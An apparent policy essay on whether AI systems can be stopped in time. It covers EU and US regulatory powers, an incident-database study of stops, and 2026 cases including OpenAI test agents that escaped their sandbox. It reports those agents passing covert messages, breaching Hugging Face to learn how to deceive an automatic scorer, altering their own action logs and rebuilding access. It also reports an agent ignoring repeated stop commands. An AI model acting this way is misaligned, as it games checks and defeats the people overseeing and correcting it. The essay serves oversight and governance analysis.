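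Outside investigators can learn a good deal when a company cooperates. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how the agents had behaved. According to Perez, early accounts described a single system that had strayed from its task, but the investigation and OpenAI's own technical report described roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages. However, the groups' report covered the agents' conduct, not the means of stopping them, and no law entitled either group to OpenAI's records. Perez would give both independent evaluators and regulators enforceable access to the evidence on which a decision to stop depends.

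Developers can fairly answer that outsiders with broad access might leak a model's weights or other secrets. OpenAI's head of global affairs supports both Californian laws in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), but would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, with consistent federal standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. The risk of leaks is lower for shutdown tests than for most others. To time a halt, a verifier needs the power to order it and logs that the developer can't alter, but not a copy of the weights.

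On competence, Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a draft of AB 1405 as "premature", arguing that AI auditing lacked objective standards and that a register would therefore lead to uneven audits and distrust. A supporter of the bill replied that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". That comparison is limited because accountants have had a long time to agree on what sound accounts look like.

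The Chamber's objection is strong when an auditor must judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. It is weaker for a shutdown mechanism, because two competent people can time the same halt and agree on the result. Knowing where to look is harder, as with Knight Capital's eighth server.

### What a European regulator can inspect

According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, without the provider's permission, if the information it has requested is insufficient or if the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, warns of a systemic risk. A provider that refuses access faces a fine.

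Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get access to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and may be able to inspect and change the system's state while the model is in use. They may get every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and possibly more. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which would make it harder for a company to behave well only during the test.

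With that access, evaluators could order a halt and time it. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, so a shutdown test would be well within the purpose of an evaluation. But the regulation doesn't require anyone to run such a test, and it leaves the Commission to design each evaluation.

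The regulation deals with independence better than the Californian laws, because the Commission selects the experts. The Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The company being evaluated can object to an expert but can't choose a replacement.

Staffing is a weaker point. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those 40 have to cover every risk from biological weapons to manipulation, and shutdown is a small part of that. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, argues in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that the Office has the legal powers but needs more resources, expertise and political backing to use them.

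The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding, based on how the evidence first appears, that the provider has broken the Act. This is much faster than a full investigation, but the Commission cannot use the power against a dangerous model if its provider appears to have complied.

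### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first made real use of these powers after agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. On 31 July, two days before the powers began, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). The companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Public accounts of the requests don't mention a test of any shutdown mechanism.

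On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that these could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, so as of 6 December there was no public sign that a formal investigation had begun.

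The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act doesn't apply. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that, after the July amendments, the Act still applies to developers "placing on the market" general-purpose models. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that using its powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

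The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that a provider's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 of the Act gives this view some support, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The Commission has also treated at least one testing accident as reportable. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software components.

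The Commission could also argue that the agents' activity on Hugging Face's servers was "testing in real world conditions", which Article 2 doesn't exempt, but this argument is weaker than it looks. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI never intended its agents to operate outside the laboratory.

On balance, the Commission has a good case where a developer later sells the model, because the risks in its development are then risks of a product on the market. The case is much weaker for a model that stays inside the company. The 35-second halt in OpenAI's Control Room applies to research jobs. If the exemption covers those jobs, a European regulator could test shutdown switches on finished products but not on unreleased models, whose behaviour people understand least. Lawmakers could settle this by ending the exemption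 once a test affects somebody else's systems.

Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin raised a different problem with Soares. A provider under investigation can say that it has shut down the offending model and is using another, and somebody then has to check whether that is true.

### Proving that a model is gone

US regulators have usually relied on companies' own statements on this point. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accepted Everalbum's sworn statement about its models, even though the agency had accused the company of keeping photos that Everalbum had promised to delete.

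In December 2023 the FTC announced a similar order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and tell outside companies that held them to do the same. An independent assessor had to review Rite Aid's information security programme, but the proof of deletion was again a sworn statement.

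The threat of a perjury charge discourages lying but doesn't prevent honest mistakes. An executive can truthfully swear that staff deleted every copy they knew of, while an engineer's old backup remains on a forgotten drive. The risk was greater at Rite Aid because it had hired two outside companies to help build its system, so copies might have been on computers it had never controlled. The risk is also greater for a frontier model that runs in several cloud companies' data centres.

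Sending forensic investigators to every case would be expensive, and FTC orders normally let the agency demand further records and interview staff. A company that disobeys an order can face heavy penalties. But the FTC is likely to investigate only if someone gives it a reason to doubt the company's statement, and a hidden copy of a model gives no outward sign until someone runs it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require a forensic audit after the order, which is a clear improvement for verifying a halt. Auditors can use the servers' logs to establish when the servers received the order, when they first refused a request and whether any later request got through. This is good evidence about that shutdown but weaker evidence about the next, since the company may have changed its software by then. If the switch failed, the auditors would learn of it only after the emergency.

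Even a thorough audit can't prove that no copy of a deleted model exists, but it can make a surviving copy less likely. Auditors can search the developer's storage and backups for files that match the model's digital fingerprint. They can also trace each time someone copied the weights, but only if the developer was already recording those copies. A law that could require a developer to withdraw a model should therefore also require it to keep this record from the day training begins, in a place where its staff cannot edit it.

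## What has happened when AI systems needed to be stopped?

In about four out of five publicly reported cases of AI harm, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm, according to Perez, who sorted nearly every incident in the AI Incident Database. The study does not cover two later episodes, in June and July 2026, but the companies involved published enough to show who could stop the systems, who did, and how long it took.

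### How Perez counted stops

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, maintains the database, which is modelled on aviation accident registries. Each entry describes an alleged harm or near miss that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez used the May 2026 version, which contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez developed the method on 80 of these and studied the other 1,400.

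Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each sorted all 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. They read the database's summary of each incident and up to eight reports about it, then answered three questions:

- Was the AI system central to the harm?
- What, if anything, stopped the system?
- If nothing stopped it, could something have done so?

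Perez fixed the questions and definitions before the models began. Where the models disagreed, Perez either judged the case personally or applied rules registered before the final count. Cases that those rules didn't settle were decided against the article's argument, so an incident that might or might not have involved a stop counted as one. The first question removed 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

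Perez counted a stop only when something interrupted the system while it was in use. A later apology, software patch or lawsuit did not count. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, and the driver died. Perez recorded no stop because nothing interrupted the car.

Other cases are harder to classify. A few weeks after the Tesla crash, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley and continued its patrol. The centre took its robots off patrol within days, but the study does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. Yet it does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, even though one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian.

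### What stopped harmful systems

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%). In the other 241, the most common reason for a stop was a private organisation's own decision (76 cases). Government bodies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms, cloud companies and similar providers cut off 34 systems, and technical mechanisms built into the system stopped the remaining 32.

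The government stops include the 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which is in the database because flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. One of the court orders, from Brazil, halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022. Of the 41 court-ordered stops, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights law, and 13 on private claims, such as breach of contract.

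The 972 incidents without a stop vary widely. The Tesla crash was over before anyone outside the car could have acted. American courts used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, for years after researchers had documented its errors and racial bias. Judges and officials had plenty of time to stop COMPAS, so its continued use is much stronger evidence of how institutions behave than the Tesla crash is.

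### Missing laws, missing technology and unused switches

Perez judged that the system could have been stopped, at least in principle, in all 972 incidents without a stop. In 340 of them, someone had a means of stopping the system but did not use it. In the other 632, nobody had provided a means of stopping it.

In 506 of those 632 incidents, including COMPAS, the missing element was legal or institutional. The technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the authority to use it or to make the operator use it. The other 126, including the Tesla case, had a technical gap because nobody had yet built a mechanism that could recognise the hazard in time.

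The pattern depends on how autonomous the system is. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision. This definition includes self-driving cars. Assistive systems help a person make a decision. The table combines the published counts and percentages, and the figures for unused stops are calculated by subtraction.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal element missing | Technical element missing |
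|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Where a stop was absent, the cause was a legal gap in 87% of cases involving non-agentic systems but only 14% of those involving agentic ones. The share also varied by type of harm, from 83% to 92% for informational, societal and economic harm to 20% for physical harm.

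Among agentic systems, an available stop went unused in 47 incidents, compared with 30 in which the technology to stop the system was missing. A law requiring companies to build better switches would have made no difference in those 47 incidents, because somebody still had to notice the problem and decide to act.

Agentic systems were also more likely to be stopped, at a rate of 32% compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are more wary of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

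Perez found only two cases in the database of an AI system resisting a stop. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept bringing up the same political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

### Which findings hold up

The 80% figure describes the database, not AI in general. Successful stops are probably underrepresented, because newspapers often have nothing to report when an engineer halts a faulty system before it hurts anyone. The database also favours recent and visible harms. Half of its incidents date from 2024 or later, and a deepfake of a politician attracts more attention than a quiet error in a bank's software.

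The figure is fairly secure as a description of the database, though. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents. Among the 677 incidents that they classified identically throughout, 82.6% had no stop. Resolving the disputed cases the other way raises the share to about 86%. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five. Both models can evidently make the same mistake, but only a very large number of shared mistakes would overturn a four-to-one majority.

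The finding that built-in switches were the rarest kind of stop is weaker, because they accounted for only two fewer incidents than cutoffs by platforms and cloud companies. A safer conclusion is that built-in switches were a small minority of stops.

The models agreed much less often, in 60% of incidents, on whether a stop would have been feasible. They scored 0.32 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez points out that this scale can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, but the disagreement was real. Much of it concerned operators who could have switched off their own systems but had no legal duty to do so. In 273 of the 972 incidents, one model judged that a stop was available but unused, while another judged that the legal power to compel it was missing.

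The least secure finding is that legal gaps greatly outnumber technical ones. A rule fixed in advance classified deepfakes and similar AI-generated content as legal gaps, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. Someone could reasonably object that reliable technology for screening out such content doesn't exist either. Perez tested the rule's effect by reclassifying the 78 disputed cases it had settled, and the legal share fell from 80% to between 68% and 77%, depending on which categories those cases were moved to.

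That test is too weak, because the models also applied the rule themselves. In a word search of their explanations, both models cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases, and at least one did in 404. Leaving out the 249 reduces the legal share to 67%, and leaving out all 404 reduces it to 45%. Apart from deepfakes and similar content, the data therefore do not establish whether law or technology is more often missing.

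The reversal for agentic systems does not depend on the deepfake rule, but it rests on only 35 incidents, on the models' judgements of autonomy, which were less reliable than their other judgements, and on a breakdown that Perez had not planned in advance. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, so they show more about the difficulty of stopping a car than about agents that pay invoices or book operations. The figures for physical harm also cover a mix of systems. Of the 51 technical gaps in that group, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

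### June 2026: Anthropic withdraws two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic removed some safeguards from Mythos 5 and released it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies, through a programme run with the US government.

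Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received the government's directive. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in the Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), the order was to suspend access by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order. The company had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

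Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic's other models stayed available. The exact time of the shutdown is not public, but the technical part evidently took hours at most.

It is less clear who had the authority. The government did not publish the directive or state its legal basis, and an executive order on AI from the previous week did not provide one. Even if export-control law allowed the Commerce Department to block foreign nationals, the directive, as Anthropic described it, did not require a shutdown for Americans. Anthropic plainly had the right to withdraw its own product, but it did so for everyone only because it could not separate its users by nationality.

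The company could shut the models down for everyone but lacked the narrower control that the order required. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note, advises developers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls would allow a more selective shutdown, but companies would have to collect personal documents from a very large number of people just to let them use a chatbot.

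The parties also disagreed about the evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the directive gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that the government knew of a way to bypass the safeguards. This concern was reasonable, because the classifiers were the main difference between a model open to the public and one reserved for vetted defenders. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

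If Anthropic was right about the other models, the withdrawal achieved little, because anyone blocked from Fable could have used one of them instead. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was right without seeing the government's evidence. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process "grounded in technical facts". Whether or not the order was justified, an official who stops a service on this scale should give the company enough detail to fix the fault.

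In the abrupt withdrawal, cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies lost Mythos at the same time as everyone else, although the government had helped give it to them. Neither side appears to have had any duty to weigh that loss.

Restoring access took much longer than removing it. Perez reports that the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the demonstrated bypass, the government validated it, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. The procedure was sensible, but Anthropic's customers could not have known in advance what would end the shutdown, or when.

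In the same month, the government also asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6, this time without issuing a directive. OpenAI complied under protest and released the model on 9 July. The request rested on voluntary agreements, so the government could influence the release but had no clear legal power to stop it.

### July 2026: agents escape from an OpenAI test

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running many copies of them as agents with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Most were copies of an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they left one another messages in a shared store of software components, used flaws in that store to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

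The test included problems that may have been impossible to solve. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when it gave them such a problem and a lot of time to work on it. Outside investigators found that the agents had already learned to produce answers without solving the problems properly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages took part.

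Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. Anyone who relied only on those records to decide whether to stop the agents could therefore have been misled.

### Hugging Face stops the intrusion

Hugging Face ended the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction, puts the last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut network access. According to OpenAI's records, agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July. The intrusion therefore lasted about 58 hours.

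MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. A broader measure, cutting network access, worked. Hugging Face had both the authority and the means to do this because the servers were its own.

Detection was slower. Several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts had too low a priority and nobody connected them in time. Much of the intrusion also happened over a weekend. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

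Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in the investigation, but the commercial models it tried refused to process the attackers' commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies two of these models as Claude Opus and Fable. A month earlier, the government had objected that Fable's safeguards were too easy to bypass. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own servers, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

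Hugging Face could stop the agents only on its own systems. It did not know about the test at OpenAI and had neither the authority nor the means to halt it. OpenAI ran the test for another six days.

### OpenAI's chances to stop the test

OpenAI had the authority and the means to halt its own test at any point. Its technical report, published on 26 August, describes several moments when staff had some reason to do so.

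| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | The report describes no halt |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents that were using the software store to exchange messages and move through the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | The store had crashed, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, repaired known flaws and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
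| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool found unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | Responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |

The decision of 27 June now looks like a serious mistake, though an understandable one for competent people to make. The agents' task was to hack, so signs of hacking alone would not have seemed strange. The more important evidence was that the agents were working together and using a system that was not their target. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

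The on-call staff gave advice, but the report does not identify who made the final decision. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity after such an incident, and who may approve resuming it. The company clearly had the authority, but its employees may not have known which of them could use it.

The restart on 7 July was also poorly judged. OpenAI had removed a shared password and blocked the flaws it knew about, but the leaders running incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, through a different flaw. Six days earlier, Anthropic had brought Fable back only after the government had validated the repair. OpenAI's report does not mention any outside check of this kind before the hacking tests resumed.

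On 19 July, responders began stopping the test five hours and 34 minutes after the first alert. During that time, agents went further into OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and digital keys, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. If staff had applied the 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August, they would have paused the test about two hours before the agents read those secrets, assuming they had recognised the alert as serious enough for the rule.

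OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would be an improvement only if responders were prepared to act on the warning. An alert did reach them on 27 June, but the test continued.

### From halting a test to shutting down a model

OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the agents' last recorded action there, when its staff recovered some stolen credentials. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI blocked all new runs of the test that day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

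In this test, a safe state required stopping the agents and removing every means of access they had acquired, because other agents could use what they left behind. Some agents active on 19 July, which ran on a different unreleased model, found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator control. Responders rebuilt the affected systems and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

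Shutting down the research model took longer still:

- By 23 July, staff had reported every job using that family of models shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights.
- On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference for the model and its derivatives.
- On 28 July, in an update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the model as deactivated, encrypted and restricted.
- On 29 July, staff shut down another saved version from the same family, which they had found after the first shutdown.

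This last version was receiving little traffic, and there is no sign that it was doing any harm. Still, the company took ten days after the 19 July alert to find and stop everything in one family of models on computers it controlled. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an official who received a company's confirmation on 23 July would have needed an audit to discover that the shutdown was incomplete.

The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market in a version with safeguards that the agents in the test lacked. OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products. Keeping the model available is defensible, given those safeguards and because the research model did most of the damage. But OpenAI made that judgement itself and did not need any official's approval.

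Much of this account rests on what OpenAI chose to publish. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. Their report, Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers events only up to 13 July, so it provides no independent check on how quickly OpenAI responded to the 19 July alert or whether the shutdown that followed was complete.

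## Can the people who hold the authority use it in time?

In February 2026, an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, fatally injured Steven McCluskey. Everyone who passed him had the authority to stop it, but nobody pressed the button for more than twenty minutes. About 12 people walked by before someone called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). Perez writes that two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on.

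Other people have acted much faster. On 31 July, an escalator at the same station caught a woman's clothing, and a bystander pressed the button, Axios (2026) reports. She injured her hand, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). At a Washington Metro station, a manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a passenger fell, according to the Metro safety regulator's *2026.06.05 Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (WMSC, 2026).

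Unlike the Washington manager, who was on duty, the riders at Davis in February had no assigned role. They may not have noticed the button or realised that the man was choking. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach an escalator, which is sensible because searching for one during an emergency delays the stop.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

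Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person who supervises an AI system can reliably reduce its risks only if four conditions hold. Supervision of the hospital's scheduling agent could fail to meet each of them.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it could fail at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that makes a real difference to the system or its effects | The duty manager can order a halt, but the agent runs on the software firm's servers |
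| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it | A clerk sees the cancellations but doesn't know that the agent is making them |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | A technician has watched an uneventful screen for seven hours |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | The firm's engineer would rather wait than explain an outage |

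The riders at Davis had causal power, and some of them evidently wanted to help. They most likely lacked knowledge. Sterz and colleagues assume that an overseer already knows basic things, such as what a stop button is, but the Davis case suggests that even this needs checking.

Policy writers can easily overlook self-control. A Tesla driver who died in 2016 had Autopilot on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had used the system for months without trouble, which probably made the warnings easier to ignore.

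An overseer has to meet all four conditions before the harm happens, although the conditions don't include a time limit. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. Even a supervisor with full authority and the best intentions would have had no chance to intervene.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

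In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green studies 41 policies and criticizes lawmakers for relying on human oversight without finding out whether people can perform it. Many of the policies treat human oversight as the feature that makes a government's use of an algorithm acceptable. Green argues that if the overseer can't catch the errors, the policy reduces scrutiny of a flawed system without fixing it.

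Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who built or bought the system to the person operating it. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for someone who absorbs the blame without having control. Suppose a hospital names its night technician as overseer of an AI agent, as Article 26 of the AI Act will in effect require for a high-risk system. If the agent cancels forty operations before he sees the first one, an inquiry could blame him. By the reasoning of Sterz and colleagues, he wouldn't be morally responsible, because he lacked the knowledge and the power to prevent the cancellations.

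Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism but consider the evidence mixed. They cite studies in which operators caught automated errors. They also cite a design in which the program produces a set of answers that has a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the program acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from that set.

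Another reply is that Green wrote about government algorithms, where an overseer often has to judge whether a particular output, such as a risk score, is correct. Stopping a system in an emergency can require a cruder judgement. A ward nurse can see that something has gone wrong without knowing which of forty cancellations are mistakes. This makes oversight more promising for shutdown than for individual decisions, provided there is enough time.

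Green's remedy also allows for keeping overseers, but he wants evidence that they can do the job before a government relies on them. For shutdown, a drill would supply that evidence.

### Do overseers notice errors and intervene?

A randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Green some support. In it, 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Extra effort may also discourage people from halting a system when a halt requires a phone call, a form and a second signature.

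People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared trainee officers at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong answer on the system's advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. If the advice is a correct alarm from monitoring software, rejecting it leaves a dangerous system running. OpenAI's on-call staff made roughly that mistake on 27 June, when they advised that the hacking test could continue.

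*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which a person ran three experiments with a lead AI agent and several subordinate agents. The person detected 12% of the subordinate agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The agents also caught many errors. The person often caught problems that needed scientific judgement or a look at the plotted results, which is some reason to keep a human in the team, but detection rates this low make a person a weak final safeguard.

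When people step in, they tend to respond to a lack of progress. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and could take over at any time. They usually did so when the robot stalled, and their corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 52% to 70% of cases. One small simulation study is weak evidence, but the pattern is worrying because AI agents can make mistakes without stalling. The furniture maker's invoice agent looked as if it was working perfectly because it sent a payment every minute, even though some went to the wrong accounts.

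None of these experiments put participants under the pressure of a real emergency. Findings conflict on whether time pressure makes people defer to a machine more, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

Interviews help explain why attention lapses. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. They found that developers oversee an agent before it runs, by restricting what it can do and planning the work with it, then monitor it live and review the work afterwards. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on the same interviews to describe shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users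 see so many requests for permission that they stop reading them.

That paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Its practical proposals, which include rotating overseers and training them to recognise their own fatigue, are still reasonable. A company could also ask overseers to approve only the actions it can't undo.

### When the stop comes too late or doesn't work

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them by how the interaction between person and system broke down. In 60 incidents, the problem was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect. In 54 of these, the system was working with little human involvement. In 42 incidents, someone tried to stop the system or hand control to a person, but the attempt failed. The categories overlap, and the counts cover publicly reported cases, so they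 can't be used to estimate how often agents fail in general.

One of the failed attempts involved a director of alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. When an agent began deleting her email inbox, she used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. She knew what was happening and had both the authority and the will to stop it, but from her phone she had no control separate from the chat she used to instruct the agent.

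Wang and colleagues observe that people who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction, for example through a second device or an administrator. A prohibition typed into a chat is another input to the model and can't itself block an action. The researchers also found few controls between letting an agent run and switching off the whole feature. An overseer who could stop deletions while leaving the rest of the agent running would have less reason to hesitate before intervening.

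### What a deployer can stop

A deployer can usually stop its own use of an AI system, but it can't shut down the model on its supplier's servers or for anyone else. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that some companies therefore ask for shutdown terms in their contracts before any law requires them. She adds that large companies don't always know when a supplier has turned on an AI feature in software they already use. Until they find out, they can't use their authority to stop it.

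The supplier's view is also incomplete. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a business builds on a supplier's platform as a joint product. The supplier can't anticipate every use, and the business can't inspect the model, so each may miss a fault that the other could explain.

A contract can close part of this gap. Beyond terms on who can order a halt, how fast it happens and what it covers, the hospital could require the software firm to:

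- give notice before turning on a new AI feature
- obtain matching terms from the AI company that supplies the model
- hand over the current timetable, in a form staff can use, as soon as the agent stops

The requirement that the software firm obtain matching terms from the AI company is probably the hardest to get, because a small firm has little bargaining power with a large one. Without it, the hospital has rights only against the software firm, although cutting the agent off from the booking system would still protect the timetable.

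Shutdown terms might also lead a deployer to treat safety as its supplier's responsibility. In *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, written for the Governance Institute of Australia, Popovski argues that the organisation using an agent should remain responsible for it. Its board should approve a written statement of what each agent may decide, when it must refer a matter to a person, and which decisions remain with people. Each agent should also have only the access its task requires. If the scheduling agent could propose cancelling an emergency operation but could not cancel it, the duty manager would have much less to stop at two in the morning.

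### How many agents have a documented stop?

The best independent figures come from Staufer and colleagues, who examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, which would make a manager hesitate to halt a single faulty agent.

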